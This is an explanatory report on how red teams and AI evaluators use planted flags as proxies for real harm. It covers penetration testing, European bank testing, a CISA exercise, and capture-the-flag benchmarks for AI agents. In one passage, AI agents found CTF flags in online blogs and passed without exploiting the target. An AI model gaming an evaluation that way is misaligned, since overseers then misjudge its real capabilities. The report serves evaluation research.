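# Proxy objectives in red-teaming, and whether results on them carry over to real harm

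## How an open-ended harm becomes one checkable goal

In security and AI testing, a proxy objective is a narrow, checkable goal that stands in for a harm too broad, rare or dangerous to test directly. For example, to test whether criminals could steal a company's data, a team hides a harmless item among the data, such as a made-up record or a random string of letters, and checks whether an attacker can retrieve it. In security exercises, the hidden string is called a *flag*. A *marker* is any harmless planted item that represents something valuable or dangerous. Evaluators now use goals of this kind to judge whether an AI model could help with a serious cyberattack, and those judgments depend on what retrieving a marker actually shows.

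Proxy objectives are used in red-teaming, which means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a misuser. The term comes from American war games in which "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team", according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Computer security adopted the term, and the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, and a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise the organisation's missions or business processes. In AI, many people use "red team" more loosely, for any group that tries to make a model produce unwanted output. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no best practices for doing this.

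Testers almost never produce the harm itself. Much of it is illegal, and some of it would be catastrophic. Testers can't, for instance, have people build a biological weapon to find out whether a model helps them do it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, conclude that researchers should rely on safe proxy tasks, but concede that performance on such tasks does not always predict what happens in real settings. Other harms are too rare or too slow to appear during a test. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, separate the immediate outputs of an AI system from the longer-term consequences of people using it, and argue that benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a common score, measure only the outputs. For example, stealing a customer database may take an afternoon, while the fraud against those customers can go on for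 years in places where no tester is looking.

### From the harm to the conclusion

To test for a harm, a red team defines a threat model, a scenario, a proxy objective and a success check, then draws a conclusion from the result. For example, an online retailer might fear that someone will steal the names, addresses and payment details of its two million customers.

The full harm from a data theft is a long series of events that nobody can score as a pass or a fail. Someone gets into a retailer's network, finds the customer database, copies it and stays unnoticed long enough to get away. The thief then finds buyers, who defraud the customers. Some customers lose savings, and the retailer loses their trust.

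A threat model narrows an open-ended harm to one version by stating who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. For example, a retailer's security staff might choose a small criminal gang that works over the internet, wants money and will spend a few weeks on the attack. That leaves out an employee who already has a password, and a foreign intelligence service that wants one customer's address and doesn't plan to sell it. AI developers face the same choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's criterion that it must be possible to "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm", and notes that only people inside the company approve its threat models.

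The scenario turns the threat model into a specific test. The testers get five working days, a set of tools and a scope, which is the set of systems and actions the test permits. Professionals agree on the scope with the owner beforehand in their rules of engagement. The testers still face the technical obstacles between the internet and the database, but they don't have the gang's weeks of patience or its fear of arrest, and they can't go through systems outside the scope. The scenario often leaves out detection too. If nobody watches the network during the test, or if the staff watching it know that the intruders are friendly, the test does not measure whether real thieves would get caught.

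In the narrowest version of the goal, the retailer adds one invented customer to the database, under a name that occurs nowhere else, and the testers try to retrieve that record. Testers who succeed have reached the table and read from it, which is the central technical step in the theft. But copying all two million records would take longer and be harder to hide. The testers also know what to look for, whereas thieves have to work out which of a company's files are worth taking. This goal necessarily leaves out buyers, fraud and victims, because the customer is invented and nobody is harmed when the record is taken.

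The success check compares what the testers hand in with what the retailer planted. It takes little time or money and its result is hard to dispute, but it reduces five days of work to a yes or a no. A tester who broke through every layer of defence gets the same mark as one who set off every alarm in the building, or one who came across the record in an old backup on an open server. A tester who reached the database as time ran out gets the same failing mark as one who never got in. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to the same loss of detail in tests of AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps. They want evaluators to read the logs as well, because a pass-or-fail score leaves out the actions and reasoning that led to it.

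When people draw conclusions from the test, they often add back what they removed to make the goal checkable. "These testers read the customer table within five days" follows almost directly from the match. "A criminal gang could steal the database" also requires that the gang be about as skilled as the testers, that it could take the whole table, and that nobody would stop it. "Customers stand to lose money" requires still more assumptions, about a market the test didn't examine. These claims may all be true, but they need support beyond the test result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, includes a place for evaluators to explain how measured performance connects to real consequences and where that connection is uncertain.

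Retrieving the record shows that a way in exists, but failing to retrieve it shows only that these testers did not find one in five days. As CSET puts it, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. Failure is stronger evidence when every route to the harm passes through the tested step, because someone who cannot take that step cannot cause the harm, even if they can do everything else, such as find buyers. For a theft over the internet, reading the table comes close to being such a step. It is still hard to establish from a failed test that someone cannot take the step, because a skilled tester who had a bad week is hard to tell from one who lacks the skill.

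Measurement researchers have described much the same chain in more abstract terms. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a background concept (the loose idea of data theft), a systematised concept (an explicit account of what counts as data theft here), the measurement instrument, and the measurements it yields. They object that people in machine learning appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. For the retailer, that would mean planting the record without writing a threat model. The test would still run and give a clear result, but nobody could say what the result measured.

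### One planted record, three questions

In penetration testing, an organisation has people attack one of its own systems to find out whether it is secure. The dummy record suits this purpose best, because the system under test is the one the retailer worries about, and a retrieved record points to a fault that someone can repair. The testers' skill matters only because a weak team makes an insecure network look secure.

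A capture-the-flag exercise measures contestants' skill. The organisers build systems that contestants can break, hide a flag in each, and award points for each flag captured. Because the organisers put the way in there themselves, a captured flag is not evidence about the security of anything outside the game. If the retailer's record were the flag, it would just be a prize, and the scoring would work whether or not the puzzle resembled a real shop.

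A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm. Evaluators may give the model the same puzzle a human contestant would get, but they use the result to judge whether the model could help unknown people do serious harm to unfamiliar networks. That takes a much longer chain of inference than judging a contest. Developers compare the answer with capability thresholds, levels of ability that they treat as a significant rise in risk. CSET observes that how far a model helps an attacker depends on the attacker's existing expertise, how the attacker uses the model and the network under attack, and red-teaming the model alone leaves out the network. Vaccaro and colleagues add that red-team reports rarely include a baseline showing what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Without one, nobody knows the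 uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

### What it takes for a test to be valid

Psychologists met this problem early, since nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. They say a good test has validity, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on AI red-teaming, defines as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sorted validity into types that evaluators still use.

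Predictive validity is the degree to which test results forecast outcomes outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl describe an employer who has no interest in blocks but tests how workers manipulate them because the score may predict something the employer does care about. Establishing predictive validity for the dummy record would require following many retailers for years to see whether those that lost the record in a test later suffered more real thefts.

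A test has content validity if its items fairly sample the whole range that interests the tester. A spelling test has it if it draws its words evenly from the year's list, rather than using only those beginning with A. A test that targets one record in one database samples little of what a thief might want from a company.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. It matters most where no definite outcome exists to check the test against. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 (1 would be a perfect match) with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to judge the test as a predictor of sweating. If someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other evidence becomes relevant, because the scores might reflect academic ambition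 instead. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes the ambition explanation hard to maintain. Retrieving the dummy record raises the same problem, since success might reflect skill at intrusion or only familiarity with one brand of database.

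*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines external validity as the extent to which findings hold across other contexts and settings. A result transfers if it holds in real conditions that differ from the test. A learner who passes a driving test on dry suburban roads may not cope with a motorway at night in snow. Similarly, the retailer's test results may not transfer if the testers worked on a quiet copy of the network and the thieves will face the live one, with staff on duty.

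Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a test score, not of the test itself. On that view, it makes no sense to ask whether the dummy-record test is valid in itself. The test is good evidence that outsiders can read the table, but poor evidence that a gang would profit.

For the gravest harms, the most persuasive kind of evidence is missing. That evidence is predictive validity, which requires a record of real outcomes. The review of loss-of-control evidence leaves out all validation of this kind because no gold-standard measure exists for the properties it covers. Cronbach and Meehl held that where there is no adequate criterion to validate against, investigators have to rely on construct validity and assemble the case from many sources. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first show that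 a proxy task predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble it, with an R² above 0.25 on fresh data, before they extend the finding to the dangerous task. That is a modest bar, since an R² of 0.25 means that the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other task. Going from the nearest safe task to the dangerous one would still be extrapolation.

### Passing without the ability, failing with it

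Someone can pass a test of a dangerous ability without having the ability, or fail despite having it. Messick described how both errors arise in school exams. Stray clues, or a reading passage that some pupils already know, cause what he called construct-irrelevant easiness, which makes scores too high. Heavy reading demands in a test of subject knowledge cause construct-irrelevant difficulty, which makes poor readers' scores too low.

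Kirgis and colleagues collected cases of both errors among AI agents. Some cybersecurity agents found the strings for capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs, so their passes showed only that they could search the web. In the other direction, errors in using tools accounted for more than half the failed tasks in some evaluations, and adding missing tools often raised performance by more than 10%. Evaluators have also scored refusals as failures, although a model that declines a task may be able to do it. Both errors can occur in one set of tasks and cancel out in the average score, which can then look plausible even though some of the results behind it are wrong.

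A pass can mislead even when nobody cheats and nothing leaks. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow and omits important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A model that reaches the dummy record without cheating has shown a real skill, but if it could never have done so without setting off alarms, it still lacks the ability the retailer fears.

Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the test. Contest organisers have reason to dislike both about equally. In safety work, Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that enables a malicious person to cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters. Their argument is a sound reason to make tests more sensitive, but it doesn't make a lucky pass better evidence.

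False passes become more common once people have a stake in the score. The popular form of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (repeated in *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse under pressure "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019).

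Suppose the retailer pays its security staff a bonus for every test in which the dummy record stays put. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to guard that record. *Embedded Agency* describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, drawn from work by Manheim and Garrabrant, and two are closely relevant to planted goals. In the milder one, the proxy never matched the goal perfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. In the other, hard optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, the number of flags captured may track skill well among human contestants, who learn by breaking into systems, but much less well for a model trained on thousands of published puzzles. Evidence is needed to establish whether that has happened in a given case, and Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, warn against diagnosing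 any of the four mechanisms from symptoms alone.

### How existing benchmarks fare

Two reviews suggest how carefully designers take these steps. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 AI safety benchmarks by hand. They found that 170 (81%) test only risks that the designers had defined beforehand, using fixed prompts to trigger them. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, and only two find risks that nobody had foreseen. These choices belong to the threat-model step. A test of one known danger is useful if readers understand that it covers only that danger, but designers disclosed the omitted risks for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

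In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure of safety is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass-or-fail test can count one leaked address and two million leaked payment cards as one failure each, which doesn't help a retailer decide what to fix.

Yu and colleagues argue more broadly that safety tests stack one proxy on another, and that validity weakens at each layer. Designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into prompts or scenarios, then reduce the responses to a number. Cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 roughly halves the score, but it doesn't necessarily halve users' exposure, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm. In Yu and colleagues' example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving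 hate or toxicity, so it failed about twice as often on the second group. Weighting the failure rates by how often each subject comes up in a collection of real chatbot conversations gave estimated exposures that differed by a factor of about six. The dummy record also relies on several proxies, because it represents access to the table, access represents theft, and theft represents what happens to the customers.

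The paper presents its exact counts as indicative. Many of the benchmarks it discusses also test what a model says, in 68% of cases within a single exchange, so the percentages apply only loosely to tests in which an agent has to break in somewhere and fetch something. The point about stacked proxies applies fully to those tests.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences, including benchmarks unrelated to safety. They split each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Of the papers, 78.2% define their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions are contested,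 and the reviewers name "harmlessness" as a typical case. Exact matching, which is also used to check a flag, appears in 81.3% of the benchmarks. Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks, and 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

In the sample, 53.4% of the papers offer some evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting. Reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so it may miss some of the tests that matter most for decisions about dangerous models.

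## How penetration testers choose their targets

Before penetration testers attack a customer's network, they and the customer agree what the testers may touch and what they should try to reach. Two guides describe the usual procedure. Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) wrote NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, mainly for US federal agencies. A group of practitioners began work on the other, the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), in 2009 after a discussion about whether penetration tests had any value, according to its *FAQ*.

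### From contract to report

PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates a test's scope, which defines what the testers will test, from its rules of engagement, which define how they will test it. For the online retailer, the scope might list the web shop, the customer database and the office network by internet address. The rules of engagement would cover working hours, forbidden methods, the handling of any real customer data, and whom to call if something crashes.

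Testers first rule out targets they have no legal right to attack. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) tells them to check that the customer owns every address on the target list, because a mistake could lead them to break into a hospital or a government agency. A customer also can't give permission on behalf of its cloud provider, so testers have to ask the provider separately. If the provider refuses, they have to leave its servers out of the test, even though a real attacker would still go after them.

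Customers also exclude systems that they can't risk losing. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that an organisation considers too critical for a particular kind of testing. This precaution is reasonable, but it means that a test may cover an organisation's most important systems least.

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, the testers gather information about the network and compare its software with lists of known weaknesses. They then try to exploit the weaknesses they find. A successful attack often gives them only limited access, so they return to discovery from their new position. Exploiting a weakness confirms that it exists, whereas an automated scanner can only identify possible weaknesses. The final report describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends repairs.

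Testers who reach sensitive data often shouldn't read or copy it. US law protects medical records, for example, and copies on a tester's laptop could leak. The testers still have to prove that they got in, which the PTES group compares to showing that "the vault door was opened without taking any of the money". A screenshot of a database's structure and its file permissions can be enough. The retailer's dummy record also proves access, and unlike real data, it is safe for the testers to read.

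Covert tests, which the organisation's technical staff don't know about, usually have a stopping point. According to Scarfone and colleagues, the testers may stop once they reach a certain level of access, or once their next step would cause damage. The customer then has to infer that an attacker could have taken the next step. This inference is easy for data theft, since someone who can read one row of a table can usually read the others. It is much harder for sabotage, because an intruder who reaches the control screen of a power station may not know how to damage anything.

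### A list of flaws or a single objective

A retailer can ask testers to find as many weaknesses as possible to get a list of things to repair. Or it can name something it can't bear to lose and ask whether they can reach it. The PTES group wants every penetration test to have the second kind of goal. To find one, testers can use the group's questionnaire to ask managers which data would create the greatest risk if someone exposed, corrupted or deleted it.

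The group gives the example of a company that orders a test because the payment card industry's rules require one. Obtaining card numbers would address the rules, but the group calls that the secondary goal. The primary goal is to connect the breach to whatever the business depends on. To do this, the testers must understand the company as well as its computers, and they may get it wrong.

Giving testers an objective makes the result more meaningful but reduces coverage. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that covert testing doesn't identify every vulnerability and normally exploits the most rudimentary ones. If the testers reach the retailer's customer table through one forgotten server, the retailer learns about that server. After it repairs the server, testers repeating the same test could still reach the table by another route. The PTES group therefore recommends that companies with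 immature security start with a vulnerability analysis. But a list of 200 flaws may not show whether any combination of them leads to the customer table.

Tests can also be covert or overt, depending on whether the defenders know about them. Covert testing costs more and takes longer, because the testers have to move slowly to stay unnoticed. Scarfone and colleagues consider it a better indication of everyday security, since administrators who don't expect an attack aren't unusually alert. Overt testing is cheaper, safer and more common, but it can't show whether an intruder would be caught.

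### How banks derive their flags

European financial authorities have a formal procedure for choosing objectives. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks developed a framework for testing financial firms, published in May 2018 and described in the ECB's *TIBER-EU* (short for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming). The UK has its own scheme, CBEST. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires many large financial firms in the EU to undergo such tests. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must undergo one at least every three years, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2025) reports in *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*.

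The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and follows the TIBER-EU method. If the two conflict, the regulation takes precedence, as the ECB (2025) explains in its guide for banks. The Commission defines flags as key objectives in the systems that support a firm's critical or important functions, so a flag in bank testing need not be a hidden string.

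Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a bank starts by choosing which of its critical or important functions to test. A function is critical or important if its disruption would materially harm the bank's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. When choosing, the bank considers how far a failure would spread through the financial sector and how easily another firm could take over the work. The ECB suggests a maximum of ten functions, and the bank must explain any it leaves out.

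The bank then lists the computer systems that support each function and sets at least one flag for each system. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Scope Specification Document Guidance* (2025) ties every flag to confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stays correct) or availability (the service keeps running). For instance, a bank might choose its payments function, list the system that stores payment instructions, and set the flag as altering an instruction without permission. That flag would concern integrity. The bank's management body approves the list, and the authority overseeing the test checks it.

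Once the bank has worked out which attacks would hurt it, an outside threat intelligence company spends about four weeks investigating who might attempt them. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed software and revealing posts by employees, and it studies the groups likely to attack the bank. It then proposes attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. Under TIBER-EU, the selected scenarios must together cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. Only one may depart from known threats, for example to test an attack that experts expect in the future.

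After choosing the scenarios, the bank and the intelligence company check the flags again and can change any that no longer fit, according to the ECB's *Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025). Each flag is then justified by both the bank's business and the behaviour of real attackers. Both justifications still rest on judgement, and the ECB acknowledges that intelligence companies work under limits of time, law and ethics that attackers ignore.

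The attack lasts at least 12 weeks and takes place on live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about it, because the European Commission reasons that security staff who expected a test would be more alert, which would change the outcome. The testers may enter through any part of the bank's infrastructure. By contrast, the Commission says, conventional penetration tests often examine a single system in isolation and leave out much of the organisation's people and processes.

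The Commission forbids testers to intentionally interrupt a critical function, but one of their scenarios has to involve a loss of availability. They therefore have to show that they could have stopped a service without actually stopping it.

### Help for testers who get stuck

If the testers get stuck, the control team may give them a *leg-up*, which is information or access that lets them continue, such as a description of an internal system or an ordinary employee's user account. The ECB allows this because a real attacker may have months to prepare and no legal or ethical limits, while the testers have a fixed number of weeks. Without a leg-up, the bank would learn nothing about its later barriers from a test that stalled at the first.

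The rules limit leg-ups to keep the exercise meaningful. The Commission allows them only where no other reasonable way forward exists. The control team can't hand over the flag or switch off security controls. The authority's test manager has to approve each leg-up, and the testers record it in their report.

A captured flag shows less if the testers needed a leg-up from the bank. Suppose they spend five weeks failing to enter the bank, then receive an employee's account and reach the payments system in three days. They have shown that someone who already has such an account could reach the system, but not that an outsider could obtain one. The ECB assumes that an advanced attacker with more time could have acquired whatever information the bank gives away. That may well be true, but the test doesn't check it. Anyone told only that the testers captured the flag would think the test had shown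 more than it did.

This is one reason to welcome the ECB's decision that a TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail. The flags give the testers a goal that is easy to check, but the bank learns mostly from how they tried to reach it. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the testers and the defenders go through it together step by step and discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time.

### A test of a US infrastructure operator

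*Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (advisory AA24-326A), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is a detailed public account of a red-team test. CISA attacked an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation over about three months, at the organisation's request. The objectives were what CISA calls sensitive business systems. The organisation's trusted agents, who coordinated the test with CISA, told the team where to find these systems.

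The agents later asked the team to reach more specific targets, first the workstations that administrators use to manage sensitive networks and then four areas of the network. The last area contained operational technology, which means devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

The team first sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One of them opened the malicious files, but a security product blocked them. The team then got in through a hidden program on a web server, probably left there during earlier authorised testing. About two weeks later it controlled a central server that manages logins for the organisation's Windows computers. It then reached all the administrator workstations it had targeted and three of the four network areas. It never found a route to the area with the operational technology.

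Testers can reach an objective without achieving its purpose, as happened with the workstations. The team hoped that an administrator would unknowingly move one of them to a more sensitive network, which would give the team a way in. It kept its access for several weeks, but as far as it could tell, this never happened. Under a simple score, the workstations would still count as captured.

The team also came close to the physical equipment by other routes. It entered a database that collects data from the devices and feeds managers' dashboards, and could affect the integrity of that data. It also opened a screen where operators monitor the system's status and alarms, but went no further with it because little time remained. It found no way to compromise the devices themselves. The test therefore showed that an intruder could mislead the people running the equipment, but not whether an intruder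 with more time could damage it.

The defenders' performance is harder to judge, because the organisers helped both sides. CISA considered the team's way in so dangerous that it officially notified the organisation, a warning that a real attacker would not have given. The defenders then started looking for intruders, and over several weeks they reduced the team's foothold to four machines. Later, the team and the trusted agents decided that the defenders should report what they saw without blocking it, which gave the team help that a real attacker would not have had.

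The team reached some of the sensitive systems before the defenders stood down, and those results are stronger than the later ones. The later results show that a route existed, but the defenders might have closed it if they had not stood down. For example, they had noticed unusual activity on a management server that led to six sensitive systems. CISA observes that in a real attack they would have had to shut that server down, with serious consequences for the business. The objective did not include that disruption, even though an attacker can cause it without capturing anything.

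On the Windows side, the defenders missed most of the activity. The security product that blocked the malicious files had also raised an alert, but nobody read it.

Reaching a system doesn't show how people respond, so CISA added a second phase of 13 staged events meant to provoke a reaction. In one, the team tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network. The first attempt failed, probably because a filter blocked it. The second succeeded, and the organisation cut off the channel hours later. In another, the team ran simulated ransomware that locked no files, and only two of the nine affected users reported it. These events are also proxies. CISA's team couldn't see every response, so it relied partly on what the organisation told it.

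### Where the conclusions stop

Penetration tests support unusually direct conclusions. CISA's team entered the organisation's actual database, so nobody had to argue that a stand-in resembled it. The organisation's own staff were defending it, and its managers could order repairs. The managers' authority mattered because the main difficulty was getting a known flaw fixed. The security team had already warned management about the outdated software through which the intruders could enter, and management had accepted the risk. After an outside researcher later exploited the same weakness, the organisation added a protective filter but set it only to monitor traffic.

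Penetration tests support the weakest conclusions when the testers fail, because real attackers face fewer limits. Scarfone and colleagues point out that attackers can take as long as they need and use methods that organisations rule out as too disruptive. The PTES group says that most successful deceptive messages use pretexts such as pornography or free gadgets, which a company may not want its testers to send to staff. Employees who resist the testers' milder messages may therefore still be deceived by a real attacker's.

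Results also depend on who the testers are and what they know. The organisation that CISA attacked used two security products on its workstations, and outsiders could discover only one. The team had prepared for that one, but the other blocked the team's files. A team that knew about both might have got in by email. For bank tests, the Commission requires external testers to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two colleagues with two years each. These rules exclude beginners, but they don't ensure that two qualified teams would reach the same flags.

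Even a correct result can go out of date quickly. Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot, and suggest that an annual penetration test may be sufficient, given its cost and risk. The usual interval under TIBER-EU is three years. In one of CISA's staged events, changing one setting reversed the result. The team created new accounts with administrator powers and nobody noticed, because someone had disabled the relevant alert. After the organisation switched it on, the team repeated the action and the alert appeared.

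The evidence that penetration tests predict later breaches is thin. Scarfone and colleagues write that testing can help "predict the likelihood" that an intruder will exploit a weakness, but they give no data. The PTES group relies on its members' long experience, and the Commission cites experience with TIBER-EU when it sets the 12-week minimum. Experience is a reasonable basis for deciding how to run a test, but a customer can't learn from it how much less likely a breach is after a good result, or how often a second team would agree with the first.

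Bank tests are also a poor source of that evidence. They produce no overall score to compare with later breaches, and the banks keep the detailed reports secret for good reason. If a bank fixes everything the testers found and then suffers no breach, the warning will look like a false alarm, even though the test may have been accurate and useful.

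## What a captured flag proves

The first widely recognised capture-the-flag (CTF) contest took place in 1996 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Universities, companies and military academies now run them too, and Lee, Bae and Yun counted 192 online contests between January and August 2025 (*CTFusion*, 2026). Unlike the bank tests, these contests produce public scores, which makes their puzzles attractive for comparing AI models.

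Most contests follow one of two formats. In a *jeopardy* contest, teams solve separate puzzles, each with its own flag. In an *attack-defence* contest, every team runs the same vulnerable programs and tries to steal its rivals' flags while fixing its own copies and keeping them running. Attack-defence is closer to real security work, because someone is trying to stop the attacker. But it needs several teams at once, and a team's score depends on who else enters. A single contestant can attempt a jeopardy puzzle at any time, and the best-known AI tests use this kind of puzzle.

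### A check that costs almost nothing

Software marks a puzzle by looking for a match, just as the retailer checks its dummy record. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a typical setup for AI models, in which the software ignores capitalization, accepts any answer that contains the flag and allows three submissions. Marking a thousand attempts this way takes little more work than marking one.

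Models rarely capture a flag by guessing. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, found that models often tried to guess flags by combining words from the puzzle's description, but never got one right. The software that checks flags can also reject correct ones. The AI company Anthropic had to revise some of its published results after discovering that its software had done this.

An early contest between machines used a stricter check. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven systems competed for eleven hours, without human help, to find, repair and exploit flaws in unfamiliar programs. One accepted way to prove a flaw was to read data from a secret region of a program's memory. A program that works properly never reveals that data, so reading it shows that the program has a flaw, but not what a criminal could do with it.

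DARPA's contestants had to submit the attack itself, which the organisers' software evaluated. Most AI tests built from CTF puzzles require only the flag string, so the score doesn't show how the model obtained it.

### The skills behind a flag

Common subjects for puzzles include cryptography, web applications, digital forensics (recovering evidence from files and devices) and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Švábenský, Čeleda and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity knowledge and skills taught in capture the flag challenges*, examined 15,963 published solutions and found much more emphasis on technical subjects, particularly cryptography and network security, than on human ones such as social engineering (deceiving people into giving access). That is a serious gap if a flag is meant to represent a break-in. CISA's team, for instance, began its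 attack on the infrastructure operator by emailing employees.

Puzzles also leave out some of the uncertainty of a real attack. Contestants know that a solution exists and roughly which skill it requires. Someone attacking the online retailer knows neither, and could spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. Jeopardy contests also have no defenders watching for intruders. Simulated networks restore some of these difficulties.

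The puzzles vary in realism. *Cybench* (2024), which introduced a widely used AI test of the same name, describes some puzzles as "toy" tasks and others as highly accurate simulations of professional hacking. A total that counts them equally doesn't show which kind a model can solve.

Employers and teachers treat flags as evidence of skill. The US National Security Agency, Google and Facebook organise contests to find and recruit talent, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists staff training and skill evaluation among other uses. Employers presumably find the results informative, but their use of contests doesn't show how well a score predicts performance at work.

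*Beyond the Flag* (2026), a review of contests in school education, concludes that the skills transfer to professional settings. It cites a programme whose students solved more than 70% of CTF tasks on average and could reportedly use their new skills in real situations. The 70% figure is good evidence that the students learned to solve CTF tasks, but showing transfer would require evidence from work outside the contest.

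### How the contests became AI tests

InterCode-CTF, the first interactive CTF test for language models, contained 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a contest for school pupils. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4, an early model, solved 40 of them. NYU CTF Bench followed with 200 puzzles from 2017 to 2023, taken from CSAW, a student-run contest at New York University. *CyberEvolver* (2026) could get only 192 of them to run. Cybench took 40 harder puzzles from four contests.

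These sets have become too easy for current models. The best systems went from solving under 20% of Cybench puzzles to over 80% in two years, according to *CT0* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all of the 35 Cybench puzzles it was given, in each of ten trials. Cybench was saturated, meaning that systems scored too high for it to tell them apart, and Anthropic considered it no longer informative enough about leading models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists four tests of cyber capability, none of them a set of contest puzzles.

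Saturated benchmarks can hide large differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that several benchmarks made Mythos Preview look similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because both scored close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. One remedy is to score smaller steps. *CT0* splits Cybench into 171 guided subtasks and allows one attempt at each, and the strongest comparison model scored 56.1%.

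The other remedy is a harder test, but it may not stay hard for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the four tests on Anthropic's list. The model still had room to improve on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that the security testing company Irregular built on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

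Models also do well against people. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, entered GPT-5 in one of that year's hardest contests, where it finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (July 2026) listed a few kinds of puzzle that still resisted AI agents, including new mathematical cryptography and flaws that depend on exact timing.

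Organisers have started to change the contests. The rules of DEF CON's 2026 qualifying round banned teams that were fully or mainly autonomous. The round also included formats that repeatedly evaluated contestants' programs, instead of awarding points only for a fixed string. This repeated evaluation brings back part of the check DARPA used ten years earlier.

### An audit of 1,056 flags

Milner and colleagues studied how models obtain their flags. They gave six leading models from different developers 240 puzzles from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, the training site Hack The Box and a small set called CTFTiny. Every model ran inside the same agent program, D-CIPHER, with a budget of $3 per attempt, and together they made 1,435 attempts.

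Their auditing method, CTF-ABACUS, reconstructs each attempt from its log. It orders the agent's actions and the computer's responses, then labels each step with a technique and a penetration-testing phase from the PTES standard. The audit then finds where the flag first appears and which action first actually exploits the target. A flag counts as earned if the target reveals it after such an action. If the target reveals the flag without one, the researchers call the result an "undemonstrated exploit". They classify a flag separately if it comes from an outside source or appears only in the model's own reasoning.

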